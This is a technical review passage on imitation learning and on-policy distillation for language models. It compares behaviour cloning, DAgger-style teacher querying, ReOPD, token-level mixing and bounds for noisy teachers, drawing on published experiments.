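In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe three regimes, the first of which is this limit. In this easy regime, the student can represent the teacher, and enough data drives the error to zero. They found that the benchmarks then common in imitation learning all belonged here, and that plain behaviour cloning did very well on them. In the "Goldilocks" regime, the student cannot copy the teacher exactly, but no state is more than C times as common under the student as under the teacher. Behaviour cloning then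 performs worse than the teacher by at most the smaller of CuHε and H²ε, with ε measured on the teacher's histories. In the hard regime, the student reaches states the teacher never visits, so C is infinite, and only querying the teacher can avoid the quadratic bound.

A language model is never strictly in the hard regime, because it gives no history a probability of exactly zero. But C compounds across tokens, so a ratio of 1.05 per token grows to about 10⁴² over 2,000 tokens. CuHε is then far above H²ε, and both the bound and the remedy, querying the teacher on the student's histories, are the same as in the hard regime.

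### Does querying the teacher help at all?

DAgger's bound takes ε as given and does not specify how much data the student needs to reach it. Analyses that include the amount of data have shown less benefit from querying the teacher.

Rajaraman and colleagues studied tasks with a finite set S of states and a student that may follow a different rule at every step. They proved that for any learning method there is a task on which, after N episodes of H steps, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at least order |S|H²/N. The bound holds for a deterministic teacher, even if the learner can query it at every state it visits. Some states don't come up in any of the N episodes, so the learner knows neither what the teacher would do in them nor where its own actions would lead. A task can be built so that a mistake in one of these states loses reward for the rest of the episode.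 Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate, so querying doesn't improve the worst case.

The proof does not assume that the teacher can recover from a mistake. According to later work, a 2021 follow-up found that querying the teacher reduces H² to uH in the same kind of task when recovery adds little loss. Neither result gives usable numbers for language models, because each possible history is a separate state, which makes |S| enormous.

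Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion about behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. This is the ordinary loss for fine-tuning a language model on a teacher's text. For a deterministic teacher and n demonstrations, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the student could represent. H does not appear. If only the final answer counts, R is 1 however long the response is. If every step can earn a reward, R = H and the bound is linear in the horizon, where the older analysis was quadratic.

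The proof treats each run as a whole. As in the first-error argument, teacher and student share a history until they disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them generates the run. Minimizing the log loss on the teacher's runs limits this chance directly, without bounding the error per step and multiplying by H, and a student that disagrees with the teacher loses at most R.

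The lower bound and the log-loss result are compatible because they assume different students. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a separate rule for every step, so log |Π| grows in proportion to H. Substituting this into the log-loss bound with R = H gives H² again. Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor of H when the student uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. They also assume that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly, and the older horizon dependence can return when it can't.

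Even under these assumptions, the bound is too loose to predict a real model's performance. If every parameter setting counts as a separate policy, a student with a billion 16-bit parameters has a log |Π| of about 11 billion, so the bound would become informative only after some 90 billion demonstrations. The bound is useful for showing how error scales with the horizon H. Language-model teachers usually sample their tokens, which makes the error shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. The bound still doesn't depend explicitly on H if the answer is simply right or wrong. If every step can earn a reward, learning from a sampling teacher may require a number of demonstrations proportional to H², whether or not the student can query the teacher.

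Foster and colleagues gave each student the same network architecture as its teacher, so that an exact copy was possible. They varied the horizon and rescaled the rewards to keep the total reward fixed. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the student's shortfall. When a small transformer had to close brackets in the right order, the shortfall increased with length. They attribute this to the more complex policy needed to close longer strings correctly, which the bound accounts for through |Π|.

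The log-loss result doesn't use the teacher's answers on the student's histories, so under its assumptions the teacher's reliability there doesn't matter. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method that queries the teacher can improve the bound's dependence on H for every set of policies, even when a deviation reduces reward by at most 1. Querying can still help a great deal in some cases. In one of their examples, which has only two decisions, the teacher's first decision follows a complicated rule that takes many demonstrations to copy, but its correction at the second step is simple. DAgger can leave the first rule unlearned and learn the correction from a few episodes. This works because the teacher still gives good answers after the student has copied its first decision badly.

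On-policy distillation often outperforms fine-tuning on the teacher's text, which the clean theory doesn't explain. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to noise in the teacher, while other researchers point to students that cannot copy the teacher.

### People labelling states they are not controlling

All the bounds for querying assume that a teacher, when asked about a history, names the action it would take if it were in control there. Human teachers often name a different action.

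In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten Berkeley students to teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by steering the arm with a game controller. They then gave 40 more in the same way and, separately, labelled 40 runs of the robot's own policy, with the order of these two tasks varying between students. To label a run, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to mark what the robot should have done. For each student, the researchers trained one neural network on the 60 steered demonstrations and another on the first 20 demonstrations plus the 40 labelled runs. In 30 test arrangements per student, the networks trained only on steered demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those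 trained partly on labelled runs.

The robot's own runs took it into awkward positions, some of which required backing up or changing direction quickly, so the labels may have been harder to learn even if they were correct. But a follow-up test suggests that many labels were wrong. Five participants each steered the arm through five demonstrations, then tried to reproduce their own controls with the labelling tool. The correlation between the original and reproduced controls was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. The mismatch seems to come from labelling actions without carrying them out and seeing their effect. Unfamiliar positions cannot explain it, because the participants had just performed these runs themselves.

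Simulations with a perfect teacher support this reading. Laskey and colleagues used 100 random grid worlds in which a program computed the best action for every square. They found that querying on the student's states was better for a simple linear student. For a highly expressive student, the two methods did equally well, even when the labels were random 30% of the time. Such independent noise averages out with enough data, whereas human errors that depend on the situation would not. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because a grid world is much simpler than a robot arm.

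*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) changed the procedure so that people label only while they are driving. The student controls a car until the human expert judges the situation unsafe, takes over and steers back to safety. Only these recoveries are added to the training data. The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The researchers compared the method with behaviour cloning and with ordinary DAgger, in which control switched at random between the human and the student. All three started from the same 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds.

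In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the student was making more of the decisions. Kelly and colleagues did not measure label quality, but they suspect that the drivers felt a lag in the controls and gave worse labels as a result. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the behaviour-cloned student had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger student had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger student did neither. The DAgger and behaviour-cloning figures each come from roughly a kilometre of driving, and the researchers treat the comparison only as a reason for further tests. HG-DAgger also changed which states received labels, so its advantage may not come from better labels alone.

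A language-model teacher does not have this problem. Given the same context and sampling settings, its next-token distribution is the same whether it goes on to write the rest of the solution or only scores the student's next token. Its label therefore matches its action, as the bounds require. Both can still be poor on a history unlike the teacher's own text. In the performance difference lemma, this appears as a drop in continuation accuracy at the token that led the student to that history.

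## A bound with two terms: where the student goes and where the teacher can be trusted

The imitation learning bounds measure the student's error either on the teacher's histories or on the student's own. In 2026 Liao and colleagues studied agents that take many turns with a Python interpreter or a search engine. Fresh student rollouts are slow to generate in that setting, so they wanted to train on stored teacher histories instead. Their bound combines a term for training on histories the student would not reach with a term for querying the teacher where its targets are poor.

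### The inequality and its proof

A step here is a whole turn, for example some reasoning followed by a tool call. Let d_S be the student's occupancy at step t before an update, and let ρ be the distribution of the histories it trains on at that step. Ideally, a developer would score the student against the ideal target q* on the student's own histories:

R = Σ over t of α_t E over h from d_S of ℓ( π_S(· | h), q*(· | h) ).

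The weights α_t are not negative and set how much each step counts. In practice the developer minimizes

L = Σ over t of α_t E over h from ρ of ℓ( π_S(· | h), π_T(· | h) ).

Suppose the student's loss against q* never exceeds B in absolute value. Then, for any prompt,

|R − L| ≤ Σ over t of α_t { 2B · TV(d_S, ρ) + E over h from ρ of ε(h) },

where TV is total variation and ε is the reliability error.

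To prove this, write f(h) for the loss against q* and g(h) for the loss against the teacher, so that ε = |f − g|. At a single step, adding and subtracting the average of f under ρ gives

E_{d_S}[f] − E_ρ[g] = ( E_{d_S}[f] − E_ρ[f] ) + E_ρ[f − g].

The bracket is the difference between the averages of the same function under d_S and ρ, so it is at most B times Σ |d_S − ρ|, which equals 2B · TV(d_S, ρ). The last term is at most E_ρ[ε]. Weighting the steps by α_t and summing them completes the proof.

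If the student trains on its own histories, ρ equals d_S and the total variation is zero, so only the reliability error remains. Training on the teacher's histories should keep the reliability error low, but the total variation then grows as the student's histories diverge from the teacher's.

### A three-step example

In this example with invented numbers, B = 1, the task has three steps and α_t = 1. The teacher's reliability error rises from 0.02 to 0.30 on the student's histories but stays at 0.02 on the teacher's own.

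| Step | Student's histories: ε | Teacher's histories: TV | Teacher's histories: ε | Teacher's histories: 2 × TV + ε | Teacher's histories: TV + ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Total | 0.42 | | | 0.76 | 0.41 |

The factor of 2 in the inequality is unnecessary for the losses used in distillation. It allows for a loss that ranges from −B to B, but KL divergence and total variation are never negative. When f is between 0 and B, the two averages differ most if f is B wherever the student's occupancy is higher than ρ and 0 everywhere else, which makes the difference B · TV. Removing the factor of 2 lowers the second total from 0.76 to 0.41, slightly below the 0.42 for the student's own histories.

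The training run is unchanged, so the flip is a reason not to choose histories by comparing upper bounds. The true gap on the teacher's histories could be anything up to 0.41. If the student's loss against q* had the same average on both sets of histories, that gap would be at most 0.06. On the student's histories, the gap is 0.42 if the teacher's errors all change the loss in the same direction, and it could be zero if they cancel.

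The example also requires a loss ℓ that can exceed 1, so ℓ cannot be total variation. At step 3 the total variation between the two distributions of histories is 0.25, so switching from one to the other can change the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at most 0.25. The average reliability error changes by 0.28, so ε must be above 1 on some histories.

In general, if ε lies between 0 and B, then for every choice of ρ

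E_{d_S}[ε] ≤ B · TV(d_S, ρ) + E_ρ[ε].

The left side is the bound for training on the student's own histories. For such losses, no other set of histories can have a lower bound, with or without the factor of 2. Liao and colleagues conclude from their inequality that neither extreme is always best. Other histories can have a lower bound only if ε exceeds B somewhere, or 2B with their constant, which means the student's loss against the teacher must be greater than any loss it could have against q*. KL divergence allows this, because a teacher can give a vanishingly small probability to a token that has a high probability under the student and a reasonable one under q*.

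KL divergence creates a different problem because B becomes very large. If q* gives every token a probability of at least one in a million, the reverse KL for one token can be as high as log(1,000,000), or 13.8. Liao and colleagues sum the KL over all the tokens in a turn, so B is about 2,800 for a turn of 200 tokens. A total variation of 0.01 then adds 28 to the bound, even without the factor of 2. If q* gives any token zero probability, B is infinite, because the student gives every token some probability.

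The inequality identifies two quantities worth measuring, and a small bound would guarantee a small gap. But the inequality isn't enough to decide whether a developer should train on the student's histories or the teacher's.

### From a small gap to a good student

Even a small gap between R and L does not guarantee a good student. If the gap is at most Δ for every student that training could produce, the student that minimizes L has an R at most 2Δ above the lowest R among those students. With Δ = 0.41, this bound is 0.82 on a scale that ends at 3.

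The guarantee holds only if the bound holds for all those students, and ε depends on the student. In the earlier example, the student gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the teacher is certain of the wrong one. There ε is zero, so R and L are equal on the student's own histories. Training then moves the student towards the wrong token and ε rises to 1, which could not be seen by measuring ε only at the start of training.

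R also refers to the histories that the student reached before the update. A student that learns to avoid a mistake stops visiting the histories that follow it, so its loss there no longer matters. If a weak student's current text is repetitive or broken, the histories it reached before the update may be a poor guide to where it needs targets. This is a possible reason to train on better histories, and the bound does not account for it.

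Finally, R measures distance from q*, whereas developers usually care about accuracy. Because q* is unobserved, Liao and colleagues use teacher support as a substitute, so their method depends on how well teacher support predicts reliability.

### The geometric bridge

With that substitution, they look for training histories that are close to both occupancies. At each step they choose ρ to minimize

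γ KL(ρ ‖ d_S) + (1 − γ) KL(ρ ‖ d_T),

where d_T is the teacher's occupancy and γ, between 0 and 1, is the relative weight on staying close to the student. Collecting the logarithms turns this into

KL(ρ ‖ ρ*) − log Z, with ρ*(h) = d_S(h)^γ d_T(h)^(1−γ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the KL term depends on ρ, and it is zero exactly when ρ = ρ*. The solution ρ* is called a geometric bridge. It equals the student's occupancy when γ = 1 and the teacher's when γ = 0.

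The bridge favours histories that both models produce. Suppose there are only three histories at some step:

| History | Student | Teacher | Bridge, γ = 0.5 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the student | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Typical of both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Typical of the teacher | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Averaging the occupancies puts a quarter of the training on a history the teacher almost never produces. The bridge reduces this to a tenth.

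Liao and colleagues argue that γ should fall along the trajectory. Early on, the student has had little chance to stray, so its own histories are safe. Later, they expect the teacher's targets on the student's histories to get worse, so they recommend moving towards histories the teacher would produce. The argument is reasonable if reliability falls with depth and teacher support tracks reliability. It does not follow from the two-term bound alone, which for bounded losses always favours γ = 1.

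### From the bridge to a decay with depth

Replayed-Prefix On-Policy Distillation (ReOPD) uses a fixed pool of teacher trajectories, usually left over from the teacher's own reinforcement learning. At each training step, the student receives the teacher's history up to a chosen turn in one of these trajectories. The student then writes its own action, and the teacher scores every token of it. The action is never executed, so training needs no tools.

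To turn a pool of teacher histories into the bridge, each history needs the weight

w(h) ∝ ρ*(h) / d_T(h) ∝ ( d_S(h) / d_T(h) )^γ.

The environment's replies have the same probability whichever model acts, so they cancel. What remains is the product, over all earlier turns, of the student's probability for the teacher's action divided by the teacher's probability for it. These ratios are usually below 1, since the teacher chose the actions. The logarithm of the product falls by an average of c per turn, where c is KL(π_T ‖ π_S) over a whole action. The weight at step t is therefore roughly

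κᵗ, with κ = exp(−γc),

up to a constant. Liao and colleagues found that the measured ratio did fall steadily with depth. Since the exact ratio varies greatly between histories, they replaced it with κᵗ and set κ to 0.6 in all their main experiments.

The exact weight averages 1 at each step, so it redistributes training among histories of the same depth without changing the total at that depth. Its replacement, κᵗ, is the same for every history at step t, and normalizing it within the step would turn it into 1 and remove any effect. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and normalize across steps instead, so ReOPD draws more of its training from early turns. With κ = 0.6 and 16 turns, the first three turns receive 78% of the training and the tenth receives 0.4%.

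The histories still come from the teacher at every depth, so in the bound ρ stays equal to d_T and only the step weights α_t change. With the tighter constant, the average bound in the three-step example is 0.137 per step when the steps count equally and 0.097 when their weights are proportional to 0.6ᵗ. Part of that improvement comes from changing the goal, because the ideal objective now also gives less weight to the last step.

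The decay therefore addresses the occupancy term. ReOPD uses only the teacher's histories, which already keeps the reliability term low if teacher support is a good stand-in for reliability. In later turns, those histories become less like the ones the student would reach, so the schedule reduces training on them. It doesn't identify histories where the teacher is unreliable. Within a single turn, the student still writes the text and can produce histories that the teacher rarely would.

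### ReOPD against on-policy distillation

Liao and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with Qwen3 models that could call Python up to 16 times. The teachers had 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. Each model first trained on about 2,000 example trajectories, and the teachers then trained further with reinforcement learning. ReOPD and ordinary OPD used the same teacher, batch size and number of updates. The gap in the table is the teacher's average score on six benchmarks minus the student's score before distillation.

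| Teacher → student | Capability gap | OPD | ReOPD | Gain | Gain per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B → 4B | 4.9 | 51.0 | 53.7 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| 4B → 4B | 10.5 | 55.1 | 57.2 | +2.1 | +1.3 |
| 30B → 8B | 15.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| 30B → 4B | 17.7 | 51.1 | 52.5 | +1.4 | +1.9 |

ReOPD had the higher average in all four comparisons. Liao and colleagues also state that its gains are largest where the capability gap is wide, as their account of teacher reliability predicts, but their averages do not show this. The largest gain came with the smallest gap, and the two smallest gains came with the 30B teacher. For the 4B student, ReOPD's gains were 2.1, 2.7 and 1.4 points with the 4B, 8B and 30B teachers, so they do not follow the order of teacher size either.

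The averages count each benchmark equally, although AIME24 has 30 problems and OlympiadBench has 675. AIME24 alone accounts for 43% to 50% of the gain in the three comparisons with a 4B student. The last column of the table weights each benchmark by its number of problems. The 4B student's gains now do grow with the gap, but the 8B student, with the second-largest gap, does worse under ReOPD than under OPD. The published tables don't include the spread across repeated runs, so differences of this size can't establish a trend in either direction.

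A student's accuracy also doesn't measure how closely it matches its teacher. The 8B teacher averaged 49.9, and the students trained to imitate it with OPD and ReOPD both scored higher.

On search questions, where the models could make at most four calls, the methods were nearly tied. OPD scored 40.6 and ReOPD 40.5 with the 4B teacher, and 39.1 and 39.0 with the 8B teacher. Liao and colleagues attribute the tie to the teacher remaining reliable on the student's histories. Search tasks are also shorter, so the student's and teacher's histories may not have diverged much. When one student learned mathematics and search together from two 4B teachers, the 2.1-point advantage seen in training on mathematics alone disappeared, with mathematics averages of 55.4 for OPD and 55.3 for ReOPD.

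ReOPD's savings in time and tool calls are clearer than its accuracy gains. It made no tool calls while training the student and was at least four times as fast per rollout. It was still more than twice as fast when the teacher had to generate the pool specially. Matching OPD's accuracy at that speed and without tool calls would be useful even if the accuracy gains turned out to be noise.

Another experiment supports the preference for early turns. Training on turns from the early part of the trajectories gave the best student, and a moderate decay did better than sampling all turns equally. But this does not explain why ReOPD beat OPD, because the two methods differ both in which model wrote the histories and in how much they emphasize early turns. Running OPD on the student's histories with the same decay would separate the two effects.

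### Histories from a stronger model

To test teacher reliability more directly, Liao and colleagues kept an 8B teacher and a 4B student and changed only the model that wrote the histories. The student did best with the teacher's own histories and worse with those from larger or stronger models, even though those models make fewer mistakes. Liao and colleagues take this as evidence that a teacher gives trustworthy targets only on histories like its own.

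The result shows that training histories need to be more than good solutions. It is weaker evidence about the teacher's reliability, because a stronger model's histories may also be further from what the 4B student would write, and both terms of the bound could then rise together. The experiment can't separate the two terms because it measured the student's final accuracy, not the quality of the teacher's targets.

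Smaller departures from the teacher's occupancy seem harmless. The usual pool was collected throughout the teacher's reinforcement learning, so it includes text from earlier, weaker versions of the teacher. Students averaged 53.7 when trained on that pool and 53.4 when trained on histories from the finished teacher.

### A test on much longer tasks

If the teacher's targets deteriorate on long student histories, teacher histories should help most on long tasks. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, tested ReOPD on software repair and web research, with up to 150 turns per task. In one setting, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student learned from a 27-billion-parameter teacher, and trajectories on the SWE-bench Verified repair benchmark averaged 85 turns. They trained each method three times and used the best decay they found for ReOPD, κ = 0.9. Uniform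 replay in the table also uses teacher histories but samples all turns equally.

| Scores in % | Qwen3.5, software | Qwen3.5, research | Qwen3, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 67.2 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
| Student before distillation | 53.2 | 42.5 | 10.8 |
| OPD, every turn | 56.3 | 47.2 | 18.7 |
| OPD, one random turn | 57.7 | 47.1 | 20.3 |
| Uniform replay | 53.7 | 45.9 | 17.1 |
| ReOPD | 53.9 | 45.5 | 18.3 |

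Ordinary OPD beat ReOPD in all three settings. The most informative comparison is between one-turn OPD and uniform replay, because both train on randomly chosen turns and differ mainly in who wrote the history. Training on the student's histories scored 4.0, 1.2 and 3.2 points higher. On these tasks, training on histories the student didn't write seems to have hurt performance more than any loss of teacher reliability did. Hou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their comparison included repeated runs and a tuned decay.

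Their own method adds some student histories to the pool. In a tenth of the trajectories, the student acts first and the teacher then takes over, and training uses only the teacher's turns. During training, a filter also discards responses on which the teacher's highest next-token probabilities are low on average. On the repair benchmark, success rose from 53.7% to 55.1% with the student histories alone, to 54.5% with the filter alone and to 57.1% with both. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 1.2 points, which is about one standard error with three runs each. This is weak evidence that the filter is especially helpful on student histories.

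The teacher was less certain just after taking over. In the first three turns, 35.1% of responses fell below 90% average confidence, compared with 26.2% over all the turns after the switch. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that confidence measures how certain the teacher is, not whether it is right. Confidence recovered within a few turns, which is consistent with the teacher adapting to the history it inherited, but later turns may just be more routine.

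They also found that useful turns can come late. When a model given the complete trajectory chose 40% of the turns for training, success on the repair benchmark rose to 57.3%, whereas a random 40% left it at 53.7%. The chosen turns included corrections and checks from deep in the trajectory. Training weights that decay with depth give these late turns little influence, however useful they are.

### Mixing the two models token by token

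The simplest way to mix roll-ins is to draw a fraction b of whole histories from the teacher and the rest from the student. The mixture's total variation distance from the student's occupancy is b times the teacher's distance, and its average reliability error is the weighted average of the errors on teacher and student histories. The bound is therefore linear in b, so its lowest value is at b = 0 or b = 1. Developers can also switch between the models at each token. This can produce histories that neither model would produce alone, so the argument no longer applies.

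*Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) combines the student and teacher to generate training text. The student proposes each token, which stays if it is among the teacher's 25 most probable. Otherwise the teacher samples a replacement, and the student continues from there. The student then trains on the teacher's distributions along the finished text. The teacher automatically replaces fewer tokens as the student improves. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student learning to translate Assamese, the teacher replaced 40.9% of tokens at first, 9.7% after 150 updates and 5.4% after 1,225.

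The mixed text fell between what the student and the teacher usually produce. The geometric mean of the teacher's per-token probabilities was about 0.02 on the student's own translations, 0.09 on the mixed ones and 0.64 on the reference translations. The last figure is probably inflated, since the teacher had been fine-tuned on the same set of translations. Mixing brought the text closer to the teacher's support, but these numbers don't measure whether the targets improved.

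The benefit depended heavily on the student's starting point. The table gives results for the general instruction-tuned Gemma student and for the same student after fine-tuning on the task. COMET is a learned score for translation quality, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | GSM8K, general student | GSM8K, fine-tuned student | COMET, general student | COMET, fine-tuned student |
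|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 22.5 | 22.0 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| Student's text | 25.3 | 28.8 | 36.1 | 74.6 |
| Half and half, by whole response | 26.2 | 26.2 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Token-level mixing | 29.1 | 29.2 | 75.3 | 75.0 |

For the general student, on-policy training lowered the translation score from 44.5 to 36.1. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the low quality of the student's own text. Token-level mixing avoided it. Once the student had been fine-tuned, its own text worked almost as well as the mixed text. Mixing was ahead by only 0.4 points on both tasks, which is well within sampling error on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. A smaller Qwen student showed the same pattern on GSM8K, where the advantage of mixing shrank from 2.7 to 1.2 points after fine-tuning. Mixing seems most valuable when the student's text is very bad, and brief fine-tuning can achieve much of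 the same benefit.

The rule of Xu and colleagues removes tokens that the teacher ranks low, so it can leave in mistakes that rank higher. In the problem 6 × 7 + 1, the wrong opening "6 × 8" had a teacher probability of 0.01 and would probably rank among the top 25 tokens, so the rule would keep it and the "48" that follows from it. A long series of such tokens can also form a history that the teacher would almost never produce.

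A more gradual approach samples each token from

m = (1 − γ) π_S + γ π_T.

MiniLLM's mixture had this form. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpolated Policy Distillation* that at each history the mixture's distance from the student is exactly γ times the teacher's (TV(m, π_S) = γ TV(π_S, π_T)). But they warn that small differences per token can lead to very different responses. If the total variation between the models averages 0.1 and γ is 0.1, the teacher's influence changes about one token in 100. Nearly every 1,000-token response then contains at least one change, and everything after it may differ.

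Shi and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student. They changed only the roll-in and kept the objective, data and number of updates the same as in ordinary OPD. With γ = 0.1, the student learned faster and reached higher accuracy. The gain must therefore come from the histories, though it could reflect better targets, more useful practice for the student, or both. The student was also a small base model, the kind most likely to write poor text.

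*Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a geometric mixture at each token, proportional to π_S^(1−η) π_T^η, with η varying between histories. This mixture resembles the bridge but differs from it even when η is constant, because it is rescaled at every token to add up to 1, which removes the information about how much the models disagree there. The bridge is rescaled only once, over complete histories, so it gives less weight to paths on which the models disagreed repeatedly. Sampling from the bridge would require knowing how much the models will disagree later on each path.

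Some methods bring in the teacher only when the student seems to need help. In *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), the student explores until a monitor judges that it has crossed a safety boundary. Generation then returns to an earlier point, and the teacher intervenes. The student still learns from some of its errors, but the teacher need not give targets far into a failed attempt. The result depends on the monitor detecting the right moment.

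*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) instead addresses the reliability term directly. It first uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to continue from the student's partial reasoning. The teacher then takes over when its most probable next token would begin a reflection on the work so far but none of the student's five most probable tokens would. The student resumes after a short segment. The same teacher supplies the targets for the whole response. If the preparation works, a developer can keep more of the student's own histories and so reduce the reliability error with a smaller increase in the occupancy term.

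## Bounds for noisy teachers and for students that cannot copy them

Noise in the teacher and limits on the student are two possible reasons querying the teacher helps language models more than the clean theory predicts. Researchers have proved bounds for each case, but very few of these bounds allow for a teacher that is worse on some histories than others.

### A clean expert behind a noisy teacher

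Sriraman and colleagues suppose that the learner wants to match a clean expert π* but has access only to a noisy teacher,

π_η = (1 − η) π* + η ν.

At each step, the teacher follows the expert with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution ν. For a language model, the noise could represent errors from sampling or incomplete training.

The bounds use the squared Hellinger distance between two policies' distributions over complete runs, D(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)², which ranges from 0 to 1. If the expert is deterministic and only the final answer counts, the student's accuracy is at most 4D below the expert's, so D = 0.01 means a loss of at most four percentage points.

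Suppose the learner has n recorded runs of the teacher and even knows η and ν. It can pick the policy whose noisy version best predicts the recorded actions under the ordinary log loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy satisfies, up to a constant,

D ≤ (1 + ηκ) (1 − η)^−(H+2) log(|Π| / δ) / n,

where |Π| counts the available policies, as before, and κ depends on the noise. The number of runs needed grows like (1 − η)^−(H+2). With η = 0.01 and H = 1,000, this factor is about 24,000.

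The exponent arises because runs without a wrong action are rare. In the task used to prove the lower bound, the correct action leads to the next state in a chain, and any wrong action leads to a dead end for the rest of the run. If every action changed by noise is wrong, a recorded run reaches the last state of a 1,000-step chain about once in 23,000 attempts, and only those runs contain information about the last decision.

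The lower bound has the exponent H + 1 and an extra factor of η, so in this example it guarantees a penalty of order 230 rather than 24,000. No method that learns only from recorded runs can avoid exponential growth with H in the worst case, but at low noise the penalty could be much smaller than the upper bound.

### What querying changes

When the learner queries the teacher on the student's histories, the student acts and the teacher only labels. A bad label doesn't send the run into the dead end, and once the student has learned the early steps it reaches the end of the chain every time. Let D_label be the squared Hellinger distance between the noisy teacher's labels and the student's own labels with the same noise added, both taken along the student's rollouts. Then, again up to a constant,

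D ≤ (1 + ηκ) / (1 − η)² × D_label,

and H does not appear.

The constant κ comes from a condition called domination. For every action that the expert or the student could take at a history, the noise's probability of that action must be at most κ times the sum of the expert's and the student's probabilities. Deterministic policies satisfy this with κ = 1, but κ becomes large when the noise has a high probability of an action that a policy takes rarely. For example, if the expert never takes some action, a student takes it 1% of the time and the noise takes it half the time, then κ = 50. Without noise, the squared Hellinger distance between this expert and student is 0.005. With η = 0.2 it falls to 0.00009, because the student's rare mistake is hard to detect among the many caused by noise.

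If κ has no limit, the number of runs needed depends on the horizon H again. Sriraman and colleagues propose an algorithm, NAIL, that keeps a weight for every policy the student could represent and raises the weights of those that predict the teacher's labels well. NAIL needs on the order of H² log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²) runs to reach D = ε. They also prove that in general the number of runs must grow at least in proportion to H.

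The advantage of querying depends on η and on whether the expert is deterministic. For H = 1,000, ignoring constants, NAIL's bound is only about 2.3 times better at η = 0.01 than the corresponding bound for recorded runs without domination, but about 29,000 times better at η = 0.02. If the expert is deterministic, querying is already more than 20,000 times better at η = 0.01.

The factor (1 − η)⁻² is small when the noise is moderate. It is 1.02 at η = 0.01 and 4 at η = 0.5, but it rises to 100 at η = 0.9 and 10,000 at η = 0.99, and is infinite at η = 1, where the labels are pure noise. No analysis can remove this factor, because if the noise splits evenly between the right action and a wrong one, the right label is more probable by only 1 − η, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 1/(1 − η)² labels.

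### Modular addition and school mathematics

In one setup tested by Sriraman and colleagues, a one-layer transformer had to add 31 digits modulo 7 and write down every running sum. The teacher replaced its answer with a random digit at 20% of steps. Once a history contained a wrong sum, written by either the teacher or the student, the teacher gave only random digits.

They compared behaviour cloning, ordinary OPD and a variant of OPD, motivated by their theory, in which the student always outputs its most probable token (greedy decoding) instead of sampling. They ran both kinds of OPD with forward and with reverse KL.

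With 20% noise, only 0.3% of recorded runs were likely to be correct throughout. Behaviour cloning and both versions of ordinary OPD failed to solve the task in 3 million runs, while both greedy versions reached perfect accuracy. This is probably because a student that matches a noisy teacher also reproduces its noise. It would sample a wrong digit about 17% of the time, so nearly all its rollouts would contain an error and receive random labels from then on. The right digit still has a probability of 0.83, so greedy decoding chooses it and keeps the student on histories where the teacher is useful.

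In the run with η = 0, the teacher was perfect until the student's first mistake, which isolates the effect of the teacher's failure after student errors from that of its own noise. Behaviour cloning learned fastest. Ordinary OPD with forward KL stayed near chance because the student's sampling errors produced histories on which the teacher was uninformative. Reverse-KL OPD did about as well as its greedy counterpart. A teacher that makes no errors on its own histories can thus give poor guidance on the student's, although real teachers rarely become completely uninformative after one error.

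For a more natural test, Sriraman and colleagues distilled a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model into one with 270 million parameters and evaluated the student on GSM8K. They made the teacher noisy by raising its temperature from 1 to 4, which flattened its token probabilities and cut its accuracy from 59.9% to zero. At temperature 1, every form of OPD beat behaviour cloning by a wide margin, and the forward-KL versions reached about 40%. At temperature 4, behaviour cloning and ordinary OPD left the student below its initial 9.1%, while the greedy reverse-KL version still raised it above that level. The appendix shows that the greedy forward-KL version did too, although the main text reports this only for the reverse-KL version.

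Temperature preserves the order of the teacher's token probabilities, which may explain how a student can learn from a teacher that answers nothing correctly. It also adds more noise where the teacher was already unsure, so η is not constant in this test. Both experiments suggest that how a student samples its rollouts can matter as much as whether it queries the teacher.

### Noise that changes with the history

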